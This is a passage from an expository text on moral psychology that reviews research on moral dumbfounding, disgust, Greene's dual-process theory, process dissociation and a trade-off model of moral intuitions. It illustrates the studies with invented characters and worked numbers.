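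The study's evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Lund University's psychology department issued it as a report, but no peer-reviewed journal published it. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* that it also had no specific measure of dumbfounding. At the end, 68% of the students still disapproved, for whatever reasons, and this figure is sometimes misread as the proportion who were dumbfounded.

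Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that participants did not believe the act was harmless and so had reasons all along. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings and people close to them (20).

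Royzman and his co-authors then interviewed 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of what the siblings did. The interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons students picked from a printed list fell from about 2 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. They looked dumbfounded, but all 21 still expected bad consequences. When the interviewer asked 17 of them about this inconsistency, all agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm was possible. Some had even withdrawn the reason that the act *could* have caused harm, which the interviewer's argument did not rebut. Someone who condemns drunk driving because it could cause harm needn't give up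 that reason on learning that the driver got home safely.

To find out how common real dumbfounding is, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students over a semester. They looked for people who believed that the siblings' act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Only 14 students met both conditions, and 4 of them disapproved of the act. In follow-up interviews, one changed her verdict, another changed her principle, a third explained that he had only meant that society disapproves, and the fourth remained dumbfounded.

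The same survey suggests that having a reason makes a large difference. About 68% of the 53 students, or 36 people, disapproved, so 32 of the 39 who had a reason available disapproved, compared with 4 of the 14 who did not. But the verdict might have produced the reason. Haidt had already raised this objection to a study in which people who thought that life begins at conception generally opposed abortion. He argued that the belief may have led them to oppose abortion, or a gut feeling against abortion may have led them to the belief. Similarly, a student who is appalled by Julie and Mark may expect the affair to end badly because she is appalled. Royzman and his co-authors allow for this, but reply that someone who sincerely expects harm has a reason to disapprove, wherever the expectation came from. That is a good reply to the claim that people have no reasons, but it doesn't show that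 the reasons came before the verdicts.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, objected that agreeing with a reason is different from having acted on it. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because changing and drying off is too much effort. When his friend John adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, Pat agrees, but the crowd is not why he declined. They therefore counted a principle as a participant's reason only if she both agreed with it and had stated it in her own words after reading the story. In two of their three tests, anyone who appealed to harm also had to apply that principle to boxing and contact sports. Participants read counterarguments online, with no interviewer, then chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong, it was wrong and they could give a reason, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason.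 The last answer counted as dumbfounding.

| Participants | Dumbfounded, whole sample | After Royzman's exclusions | After McHugh's exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 |
| 111 | 21 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 73 |
| 502 | 88 | 9 of 84 | 69 of 345 |

So the rate depends heavily on who counts as having a reason. McHugh and his co-authors have one very good argument for their looser exclusions. In each test, more than half of the people who said the siblings had done nothing wrong had also endorsed one of the principles that would condemn them. People can evidently endorse a principle without it determining their verdict.

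Their boxing test is less convincing. Only one of the 111 participants in the second test passed it while also stating and endorsing the harm principle, but someone can treat the risk of harm as what Ross would call a prima facie consideration, count it against the siblings' act, and still think that the value of a sport outweighs it. People may also have reasons that they don't bother to type. Dumbfounding probably occurs, but in a minority of people, and giving a reason was the most common answer in these tests. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, also found dumbfounding in samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. They suggest that people learn to treat taboo acts as wrong without discussing why, and so have no reason ready when challenged.

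Even if dumbfounding were very common, we could infer little about Ana from it. Most people have one strong reaction to Julie and Mark and little inclination to judge otherwise. Ana can easily give a reason for telling and a reason for staying silent, but she has trouble choosing between them.

### Disgust from somewhere else

If feelings cause verdicts, changing how someone feels should change the verdict, even if the feeling is *incidental*, meaning that it has nothing to do with the case. Haidt and Thalia Wheatley gave highly hypnotisable people a suggestion under hypnosis that they would feel a pang of disgust at either the word "take" or the word "often". The participants then judged six mildly or moderately disgusting stories, each containing one of the two words. They condemned the acts more severely when the story contained their own disgust word.

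Another experiment that Haidt cites comes closer to a conflict between values. Daniel Batson and his collaborators played participants stories in which either freedom or equality was under threat and gave them false readings of their bodily reactions. When the participants later chose one of the two values as the theme for a week of university events, they tended to choose the one they thought they had reacted to more strongly. This may mean that people use the strength of their gut reaction to decide how much a value matters to them. Or they may simply have believed the false readings. Choosing a theme for a week of events is also very different from deciding whether to break a promise.

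Later evidence has weakened the case that incidental disgust makes people judge more harshly. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined the results of many published and unpublished experiments. They found a small average effect, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) then organised a replication, across several laboratories, of a well-known experiment in which a bitter drink had made people judge more harshly. In the replication, the drink made no reliable difference.

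Disgust at the act itself is harder to study, because experimenters cannot easily change it without changing the act. In Royzman and colleagues' survey of 53 students, those who felt more disgust at Julie and Mark were more likely to disapprove. But once the researchers controlled for whether the students believed the relationship would be unharmed, disgust was no longer a statistically significant predictor of disapproval. The sample is small, and a correlation cannot establish causation.

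These results count against a simple theory on which moral condemnation is disgust. They are weaker evidence against Haidt's model, because an intuition need not be disgust, and Ana's feeling that telling would be a betrayal certainly isn't. But they remove one of the few direct experimental supports for the claim that feelings cause verdicts. Even taken at face value, the hypnosis study found harsher ratings of acts that were already somewhat distasteful, which is a much smaller effect than changing which side a divided person takes.

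### Fast judgments can have reasons behind them

Rationalists about moral judgment needn't claim that people think slowly before they judge. In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), the philosopher Joshua May argues that moral judgment depends largely on inference, much of it fast and unconscious. A judgment can involve steps that the person is unaware of. For example, people who hear "the dog bark loudly yesterdays" know at once that something is wrong, though most could not state the rules it breaks. Haidt's definition of reasoning requires that the person be aware of some of the steps, so it excludes every instant judgment, even one that involved unconscious steps.

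A better test is whether the judgment changes when the relevant facts do. Suppose Ana's brother had called that afternoon and said she could talk to his partner after all. Her feeling that telling would be a betrayal would presumably vanish. If so, the feeling depended on her promise, which is a reason whether or not she thought about it first. If she still felt that telling was a betrayal but had no idea why, she would be closer to the dumbfounded students.

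Haidt gives the example of young children, who often say that hitting is wrong because the person who does it will be punished. But the same children say that hitting would be wrong even if nobody punished it, and even if adults ordered it. Haidt concludes that the reason they give did not produce their judgment, and he seems right. Still, the children's poor explanations don't make their judgments arbitrary. The judgments do follow something, probably the harm, and harm is a good reason for thinking that hitting is wrong.

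Conscious reasoning can also shape later intuitions. McHugh and colleagues argue that a person who deliberately applies a rule many times, in different situations, comes to apply it automatically. They also describe how a person might learn without any rule. For example, if a colleague gossips about something told to him in confidence, you might feel uncomfortable, change the subject and decide to be careful what you tell him. You would have treated betraying a confidence as wrong without consciously thinking that it is wrong. Ana may have acquired her feeling about secrets in either way. If Tomas keeps applying his grandmother's rule, the answer may eventually come to him as quickly as it does to her.

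Haidt could accept most of this, since he regards intuition as a kind of thinking and agrees that culture and practice shape it. The remaining dispute is about how often conscious reasoning changes a verdict at the time of judging, which matters a great deal to someone in Ana's position.

### How other people change a mind

In Haidt's model, reasoning regularly helps to change verdicts only when people reason with each other. He would say that Ana is unlikely to question her own view if she thinks alone, but that Tomas will question it for her. He bases this partly on a good deal of research on biased thinking. In one study, students with strong opinions about the death penalty read evidence on both sides. They accepted whatever supported their opinions and looked for faults in the rest.

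But those students had a position to defend. Haidt says that people can reason fairly objectively if they have time, want to be accurate, have no earlier judgment to justify and are not trying to please anyone or protect their view of the world. Ana is torn between two answers, so she has less of a position to defend than the students did. But she loves her brother and has to face his partner, so she still has some wish to please. We can't clearly predict from the bias research how well she would reason alone.

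The model does predict that Ana is easier to influence than someone who has made up their mind. Haidt expects argument to have little effect on two people with strong and opposite intuitions, though it could push them further apart. He expects some convergence if at least one person starts without a strong intuition. Having two strong intuitions differs somewhat from having none, and Haidt does not discuss the difference. Still, if Ana's feelings are almost evenly balanced, a remark from Tomas that would not sway a decided person could be enough to make up her mind.

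The dumbfounding studies offer some evidence of how arguments affect people who are not torn. In the largest test by McHugh and colleagues, only 7 of 502 participants switched between "wrong" and "right" after reading the counterarguments, and another 35 moved to or from a neutral answer. In the follow-up interviews by Royzman's group, however, two of the four students changed either their verdict or their principle once they saw that the two conflicted. McHugh and his co-authors attribute this to social pressure to appear consistent. They may be right, but noticing that one's views are inconsistent is also a good reason to change one of them, and four interviews are not enough to decide between these explanations. To do that, researchers would need to compare people who hear only a friend's verdict, people who hear the friend's reasons, and people who are left to think for the same length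 of time.

If Haidt is right about social persuasion, agreement within a group is weak evidence that its members weigh their values the same way. He compares a community to a network whose members keep adjusting to one another until the network settles into a stable pattern. Ana and Tomas could reach the same verdict on family secrets because they have been friends for twenty years, and each might have reached a different one with different friends.

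## Two processes in moral judgment

Haidt thought that people seldom reason their way past a strong intuition. Joshua Greene, a psychologist who trained as a philosopher, thinks people do roughly that when they approve of pushing the man off the footbridge. According to his *dual-process theory*, an automatic emotional response to certain kinds of harm competes with controlled reasoning about outcomes. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) claims that automatic emotion drives people's disapproval of acts like pushing the man, and that controlled thinking drives their approval of harmful acts that save more lives.

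Suppose Tomas reads the footbridge case and pictures himself shoving a stranger over the railing. He feels alarm before he has compared any numbers. If he has enough time and attention, he also works out that one death is better than five. The alarm inclines him to refuse despite this calculation, and in most people it is the stronger influence. To approve of pushing, Tomas has to override the alarm, which Greene expected to take effort. The thought of pulling a lever causes much less alarm, so in the switch case most people, in many countries, follow the calculation and approve.

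The theory describes how people arrive at their answers, not which answers are right. It also does not specify which feature of pushing causes the alarm. Greene lists several candidates: the harm may be intended, be unusually direct, involve touching the victim, or require the pusher's own muscular force. He points out that the theory could be true whichever is correct.

*Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?* describes a pilot study in which almost 200 people considered four dilemmas. Only one participant would kill a patient to give his organs to five others, but more than 60% would pull the trolley lever, or divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one. People who cared only about the number of survivors would treat these cases alike. Greene can explain the difference by a stronger emotional response to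 killing the patient. But people might also refuse because they hold a principle about what doctors may do, and applying a principle can be as deliberate as counting survivors. Greene therefore needed evidence about the mental processes behind these judgments to support his claim about emotion.

### Brain scans and response times

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) scanned people's brains while they judged 60 dilemmas, in two experiments with nine participants each. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the act would cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm would not come from deflecting an existing threat. By this definition, pushing the man and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat are personal, while pulling the lever and keeping the money from a lost wallet are "impersonal".

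Personal dilemmas produced more activity than impersonal ones in three brain areas that earlier research had linked to emotion. They produced less activity in areas linked to working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, although one of these differences did not reappear in the second experiment. One obvious weakness of the comparison is that throwing people off a lifeboat differs from keeping a wallet in many ways besides how emotional it is. The scans also did not compare people who approved of an act with people who disapproved of it.

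Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004), in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, compared brain activity during difficult and easy personal moral dilemmas. In one difficult dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers, who will find and kill them all unless someone smothers a crying baby. Difficult dilemmas produced more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which many researchers think detects conflict between responses. When participants approved of the harmful act, they also showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area linked to abstract reasoning and self-control. Greene had predicted both results.

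The brain scans fit the theory, but they would also fit many others. Inferring a mental process from an active brain area is only safe if the area does little else, and Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex contributes to working memory and to decisions of all kinds. The "emotional" areas from 2001 belong to what neuroscientists now call the default mode network, and some recent research links activity there to how much detail a person has in mind, not to how emotional the content is. In the 2004 scans, one of these areas was more active when people approved of the harm. Greene's team acknowledged that this counts against any simple division in which emotion produces refusals and cognition produces approvals.

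The 2001 paper also reported response times. In the Stroop task, people are slower to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, because they read the word automatically and it interferes. Greene expected similar interference when people approve of a personal harm, and approvals were slower than refusals. McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie (2009) reanalysed the data and found that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which almost nobody approved, because the harm served no good purpose.

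An example with invented numbers shows the mistake. Suppose a person answers ten hard dilemmas, approving in five and refusing in five, and spends seven seconds on each. The person also refuses in ten easy dilemmas, spending four seconds on each. The approvals average 7 seconds, and the refusals average (5 × 7 + 10 × 4) ÷ 15 = 5 seconds. Approving looks two seconds slower, even though the answer didn't affect the time spent on any dilemma. When McGuire and his co-authors removed the easy cases, the effect Greene had reported disappeared.

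Greene conceded the point and called the reanalysis excellent detective work. He then looked at individuals in newer data. People who seldom approved of the sacrifice took longer to approve than to refuse, but people who often approved were quicker to approve. He suggested that another process speeds up the second group. A simpler explanation is that people are slow to give whichever answer is unusual for them. If so, a slow answer is a sign of a hard choice and only weak evidence of whether the person was calculating.

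### Distraction and haste

If approving of a sacrifice takes controlled thinking, occupying a person's attention should interfere with it. Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) tested this on 82 participants in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*. Each dilemma appeared on a screen letter by letter, with a stream of digits running underneath. In one condition, participants also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. The extra task made them slower to approve of the harmful act but no slower to refuse. People disagree about all of these dilemmas, so McGuire's objection doesn't apply.

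But the extra task did not change how often people approved. Greene had predicted that approvals would become slower, rarer or both, so the result was a partial success for the prediction. For someone interested in verdicts, the unchanged approval rate matters more than the slower approvals.

Many researchers have since looked for this effect, using distracting tasks, deadlines, exhaustion, and instructions to think carefully. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The pooled effect on approval was in the direction that Greene's theory predicts but close to zero, at 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). Limiting the analysis to contested personal dilemmas, the kind Greene recommends, gave 0.05. Small studies with results against the theory also seemed to be missing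 from the journals, and two methods of correcting for this gave estimates of −0.02 and −0.11.

A defender of the theory might reply that a short memory task does not stop anybody from noticing that five is more than one. When Rehren looked only at the studies that had checked that their manipulation worked, the effect was 0.11 and statistically significant, though not reliably different from the effect in the others, so the reply remains possible. But Tinghög and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, found no significant effect in one of the largest of these experiments. Participants approved in 48.6% of dilemmas when they had to hurry (543 people) and in 45.3% when they had to wait before answering (559 people), a difference in the opposite direction from the one Greene predicts.

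Trémolière and Bonnefon varied the number of lives at stake. Remembering a complicated pattern of dots made people less willing to kill one person to save five, but not less willing to kill one to save 500. They took this to mean that a large enough benefit is obvious without effort. Quinlan and Cohen describe a rival reading, based on the participants who had an easy pattern to remember, who were no more willing to kill to save 500 lives than to save five. If careful thought about outcomes produces approval of the killing, the larger benefit should matter most to people with attention to spare.

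Overall, the load experiments give little support to Greene's theory as an account of which verdicts people reach. Rehren counted verdicts, not response times, so the slowing that Greene's team found in 2008 may well be real, but people can take longer to answer without being more likely to change their answer.

### Patients with damage to an emotional area

Brain scans can't show whether emotion causes a moral judgment or follows from it. Studies of people who have lost part of their emotional capacity come closer to showing this. The *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, is necessary for normal emotion, especially social emotions such as guilt and compassion. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six people with damage to this area on both sides of the brain, twelve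 with damage elsewhere in the brain, and twelve healthy people. The six had largely normal intelligence, but their bodies hardly reacted to disturbing pictures, and their families said they showed very little empathy, embarrassment or guilt.

All three groups judged 50 scenarios. The patients answered much like everyone else when the scenario was non-moral or impersonal. Like nearly everyone, they also rejected the harm in eight personal scenarios with no real conflict, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the trouble of looking after it. They differed only in the 13 contested personal scenarios, and in each of these a larger share of the patients than of the other groups approved of the harm.

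The researchers expressed the difference as an odds ratio of 4.70 compared with the healthy group and 5.38 compared with the other brain-damaged group. Greene later described this as "approximately five times more utilitarian judgments", but an odds ratio compares odds, not numbers of judgments. If healthy people approved half the time, their odds of approving would be 1 to 1. The patients' odds would then be 4.70 to 1, which means approving about 82% of the time. That is still a big difference, though six patients are too few to measure it precisely.

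Koenigs and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that the patients still know the ordinary rules, such as that one shouldn't hurt people and that saving more lives is better. When only one rule applies, they follow it like anyone else. When two rules conflict, they lack the revulsion that inclines healthy people against hurting anyone. This explanation fits the results well. It also matters to the study of moral conflict, because it suggests that emotion adds weight to one of the values a person already holds.

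The patients are not simply unemotional, however. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People with the same kind of damage reject unfair offers unusually often, apparently out of anger. Koenigs and colleagues reply that anger at how one is treated is a different emotion from concern for strangers, and that the damage affects the two differently.

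The damage may also do more than remove an aversion to harm. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of patient studies, reports that these patients judge attempted and accidental harms mainly by their outcomes and neglect what the person intended. Someone who can't give intentions their usual importance might approve of pushing the man for that reason alone. Damage to the hippocampus, an area better known for its role in memory, has the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* reports that patients approved of contested personal harms less often than healthy people did. Perhaps people have to picture the five survivors before they can outweigh the man on the bridge. Still, the ventromedial patients' judgments are the best evidence that an emotional process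 influences verdicts in sacrificial dilemmas. They are much weaker evidence for the other half of Greene's theory, that people who approve do so by controlled reasoning.

### Scoring two inclinations separately

In ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, people who are concerned for the five and people who are indifferent to killing can give the same answer. Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski (2013) therefore developed *process dissociation*, a method that scores concern for outcomes and aversion to harm separately. They added dilemmas in which harming someone would do more harm than good, comparable to pushing the man only to stop the trolley from scratching an empty car. In that case, both concern for outcomes and a norm against killing favour refusing.

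The method assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability *U*. When she does not, she follows the norm against harm with probability *D*, and otherwise she accepts the harm. So she refuses a pointless harm at the rate *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*, and refuses a beneficial one at the rate (1 − *U*) × *D*. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second by (1 − *U*) gives *D*. If Ana refuses 90% of pointless harms and 50% of beneficial ones, her scores are:

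- *U* = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4
- *D* = 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.83

Ana is an imaginary person who is fairly sensitive to outcomes and strongly averse to harm. She illustrates how one person can have both inclinations and be torn between them. The table compares her with three other imaginary people.

| | Refuses pointless harm | Refuses beneficial harm | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
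| A callous person | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Someone who never interferes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Someone who judges only by outcomes but slips one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Ana and the callous person would get the same score on ordinary sacrificial dilemmas because each approves half the time. Process dissociation improves on this because it distinguishes them, but its scores for the people in the other two rows are misleading. The person who never interferes gets a perfect score for following the norm, though he may not care about it. The person who judges only by outcomes has no norm against harm, but her slips give her a *D* of 0.5.

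Greene's theory predicts that distraction lowers *U*. Conway and Gawronski found this in an experiment with 56 students who had to remember a string of characters. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) reviews this and several similar findings. But when Rehren pooled twelve such studies, with 2,577 participants, the effect on *U* was 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.23. There may be a small effect, but the evidence for it is weak even with this many participants.

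Gawronski and his collaborators later introduced the *CNI model*, which adds a third score. In this model, a person goes by consequences with probability *C*. If she doesn't, she goes by the relevant norm with probability *N*. If she does neither, she does nothing with probability *I* and otherwise acts. Estimating all three requires dilemmas in which the norm calls for action, like the reversed footbridge case in which a bystander can catch a falling man. The person who never interferes now correctly gets 0 for consequences, 0 for norms and 1 for inaction.

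Quinlan and Cohen object that both methods assume much of what they are supposed to test. The researcher decides in advance which answer a concern for outcomes favours and which the norm favours, but participants may see it differently. Neither method allows for a person who judges by something else, such as what a decent person would do. The equations also assume that a process, once engaged, always produces the "right" answer, so a mistake counts as the process not having been engaged.

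The last of these complaints damages process dissociation, as the fourth row of the table shows, but it does less harm to the CNI model. If the same person slipped one time in ten in all four kinds of dilemma, she would score 0.8 for consequences, 0 for norms and 0.5 for inaction, so her mistakes would no longer be misread as adherence to a moral norm. The broader complaint seems right but a little overstated. Data that only make sense if there are two processes can't prove that there are two, but an imperfect classification of answers can still carry information. If distraction reliably lowered one score and left the other unchanged, anyone who believed in a single process would need to explain why. But the effect has turned out to be very weak, which is a problem for Greene.

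### First answers and second answers

In some versions of the theory, people first have an intuition against the harm, and some of them later correct it by thinking. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) tested this by asking for two answers to each dilemma. Participants gave the first under a tight deadline while keeping a pattern of dots in mind, which left them little chance to deliberate. They then saw the dilemma again and could take their time.

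Quinlan and Cohen report that people approved of the sacrifice both times in about 74% of cases. In about 11% they refused at first and then approved, the pattern the correction story predicts, and in about 10% they refused both times. So about 87% of final approvals were also initial approvals. Most people who favoured saving the greater number evidently did not need reasoning to overcome an opposing first reaction.

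In the remaining cases, about 5%, people must have approved at first and then refused. This allows a fairer comparison of how often people switched from each first answer. They switched after about half of first refusals (11 out of 21) and about one in sixteen first approvals (5 out of 79). Thinking things over therefore moved people towards the sacrifice more often than away from it. But carelessness would produce some of this difference too. If most people favour approving and a few of them hit the wrong key in a hurry, a large share of the first refusals will be slips, which people will correct when they get the chance.

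People who refuse to break a moral norm for a better outcome also seem to notice what they are giving up. In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) gave participants dilemmas in which outcomes and norms favored either the same choice or different ones. Participants were less confident when the two conflicted, and a demanding memory task did not remove this difference. Białek and De Neys concluded that concern for outcomes can also be intuitive.

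These findings undermine the idea that one consideration is fast and the other slow, but not the idea that there are two. Tomas may feel straight away both that he mustn't push the man and that he mustn't let five people die. It is then harder to explain how he decides between these intuitions, and Ricardo Guzmán's group and Greene have since argued about this.

### Values of acts and values of outcomes

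In 2013, Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett separately proposed a different way to distinguish the two processes, borrowed from research on how animals, people and computer programs learn from reward and punishment. In *model-free* learning, a learner stores a value for each act and adjusts it after each result. In *model-based* evaluation, the learner works out an act's probable results in the present case and judges the act by them.

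A common rule for model-free learning is new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value). Suppose that Ana, as a child, tells a cousin's secret and the cousin bursts into tears. If that result counts as −10, the learning rate is 0.3 and the starting value is 0, then the value of telling secrets is −3 after one such episode. After a second it is −3 + 0.3 × (−10 + 3) = −5.1, and after a third it is −6.57. As an adult, Ana needn't picture anyone in tears to feel that telling is bad, because she now associates the feeling with the act itself. For the same reason, the feeling does not immediately change when telling would do good.

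This offers an explanation of the trolley cases. Nearly everyone has learned as a child that shoving people leads to crying and scolding, but hardly anyone has learned anything similar about levers. So pushing has a very negative stored value and pulling a lever has a roughly neutral one, while a model of the outcomes favours acting in both cases. Cushman and other collaborators had earlier asked people to perform pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun at an experimenter. Although the participants knew that no harm would follow, their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched somebody else do the same thing, which is what one would expect if the aversion is to the act itself.

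Crockett added a third system, which she called Pavlovian. It consists of inborn reactions, such as holding back when something bad is about to happen. This system could make people reluctant to act even if they have learned nothing about the act.

Research on psychopathy fits the learning account reasonably well. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making* (Greene and Young, 2020) describes James Blair's proposal that psychopathy comes mainly from a malfunction of the amygdala, a brain area crucial for learning to connect things with reward and punishment. It also cites a study of imprisoned psychopaths whose brains responded less than usual to signs of distress. In the example above, if the cousin's tears counted as −1 instead of −10, three episodes would bring the value of telling only to about −0.66. Such a child could know that telling secrets is against the rules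 and still feel almost nothing about doing it.

The learning account no longer opposes emotion to reason, since both kinds of evaluation attach good or bad values to things. It also doesn't require outcome-based answers to be slow, because comparing one death with five takes very little modelling. On both points it fits the two-response studies better than the original theory does. However, it is harder to test. Few people have pushed anyone off a bridge, so the account needs a rule for which past acts are similar enough for their value to carry over, and a loose enough definition of similarity could explain any answer.

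Ana's conflict tests how far either version extends. She has learned that betraying a confidence is bad, and surely that lying is bad too. Both of her options tonight may therefore feel wrong for the same kind of reason, before she has considered any outcomes. Sophie's two options have the same learned value and equally terrible outcomes. People can be badly torn without a clash between two processes, though such a clash may be one source of moral conflict. Sacrificial dilemmas make the clash look typical because philosophers and psychologists designed them to set a repellent act against a good result.

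### Willingness to sacrifice and concern for everyone

Kahane and his collaborators had already found that approving of the sacrifice is not associated with impartial concern for others. In 2018, they proposed that the attitudes psychologists call utilitarian have two largely separate dimensions. *Instrumental harm* is the willingness to harm some people as a means of helping more. *Impartial beneficence* is the belief that everyone's welfare matters equally, even when acting on that belief would leave oneself much worse off.

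They built a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, to measure each dimension. One item about impartial beneficence is whether a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save somebody else's life in an emergency. An item about instrumental harm is whether it is right to harm an innocent person when this is necessary to help several others. Among ordinary people, scores on the two dimensions were only weakly related. People high in impartial beneficence tended to have more empathic concern for others, while people high in instrumental harm tended to have less.

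Other research supports the second half of that contrast. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* reports the result in its title and points out that someone could approve of a sacrifice because of either strong cognitive control or a weak emotional response. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, a study of people who have trouble identifying their own feelings, also describes two paths to the same answer. People who enjoy thinking hard or have more working memory approve more often, which is evidence for the path through reasoning. Both paths are compatible with Greene's theory, since lacking the emotional response should have the same effect as overriding it, but this means that approval alone is not evidence that a person has reasoned.

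The two dimensions may also differ in how they respond to deliberation. Capraro, Everett and Earp (2019) found that encouraging people to rely on intuition made them less favourable to instrumental harm but did not affect impartial beneficence. If this result holds up, controlled reasoning is connected with at most one part of utilitarian thinking, the acceptance of instrumental harm, which a callous person could share. A defender of Greene could fairly answer that his theory was never about donors to distant charities, but that answer limits the theory to how people resolve one sort of conflict.

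In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane goes further and argues that common-sense morality explains ordinary people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas better than either philosophical theory does. Common-sense morality includes both a duty to save lives and a duty not to kill. On this view, Tomas weighs the same two duties in both cases, much as Ross would have done, rather than switching from one moral theory to the other. He approves of pulling the lever but refuses to push the man because he finds the duty not to kill more stringent on the bridge.

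## How the mind weighs one value against another

Kahane suggests that Tomas weighs a duty to save lives against a duty not to kill, but this doesn't explain how anyone does the weighing. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) propose a mechanism in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. They think that when a person's moral intuitions clash, her mind ranks every solution she can conceive of by how right it is, works out separately which are available, and picks the highest-ranked one that is available. They call the ranking a *rightness function*. The mind builds it for one situation and then lets it fade. The person is aware only that one option feels right.

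One of their examples is a forager whose catch is too small to feed his sick brother. His neighbour has ten smoked fish left and won't give him any more. The forager thinks it would be wrong to steal from her and wrong to neglect his brother, and he may end up feeling that it is right to steal three. The footbridge case doesn't allow a compromise like this, because the only options are to push the man or not. Guzmán and his co-authors therefore needed a sacrificial dilemma with options in between.

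### Two values on two axes

In their *war dilemma*, country A is certain to defeat country B, whose rulers started the war against the will of its civilians. If A uses only conventional weapons, 6 million conscripted soldiers will die, about half from each side. If A bombs B's cities and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also combine the two, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills.

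A graph can show the choice, with civilians spared along the bottom and soldiers saved up the side. The available options lie on a straight line from 4 million civilians and no soldiers to 6 million soldiers and no civilians. Sparing 3 million of each might be better than anything on the line, but it isn't available. The rightness function gives every point on the graph a height, which increases as more people survive. The person's judgment is the highest point on the line.

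Where that point falls depends on the shape of the ground. The table shows two scores for each of the five options that participants saw for this scenario, with numbers of people in millions.

| Civilians spared | Soldiers saved | Score with fixed weights | Score with diminishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | **8** | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | **2.19** |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2.03 |
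| 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.53 |

Someone using the fixed weights counts each civilian as two soldiers and adds up the total. They prefer to spare every civilian when each civilian death saves one and a half soldiers, but would prefer to kill all the civilians if each death saved three. Their preference switches from one extreme to the other when the number of soldiers saved per civilian death passes two, and they never prefer anything in between.

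The last column uses the formula √(0.61 × civilians spared) + √(0.39 × soldiers saved). Square roots grow ever more slowly, so the first million civilians spared adds more than the fourth, and the best option is a compromise. Guzmán and colleagues estimated the weights 0.61 and 0.39, slightly simplified here, from their participants' average answers to this version of the dilemma. If people weigh values this way, how much one value counts against another depends on how far the option already satisfies each of them, so it can't be given as a single number. The earlier table of Ana's and Tomas's weights left this out.

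### What participants chose

Guzmán and colleagues recruited 1,745 American adults online in 2016. Each judged 21 scenarios of the war dilemma twice. Between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian death would save between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes, and the other fifteen also offered compromises. The researchers asked participants for the answer they *felt* was right, even if they *thought* a different answer was right.

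In one round, as in the example above, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other round, either the civilians had supported the war (845 participants) or the soldiers had volunteered (900 participants).

Overall, 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once. In each version, 85% of those who compromised did so three or more times, and they chose a compromise in 58% of the scenarios that offered one, so these choices were unlikely to be mistakes. Participants also saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

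Participants also responded to consent. In the fitted rightness function, the civilians' share of the weight was 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. The individual answers fit the same pattern. This matters because an average can look like a compromise even if half the participants spare every civilian and the other half spare none. Across all 21 pairs of scenarios, 69% of participants never put more of the unwilling group to death when the other group became willing. Fewer than 1% of simulated participants were this consistent when each of their answers was drawn at random from the real answers to the same scenario.

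### A test of consistency

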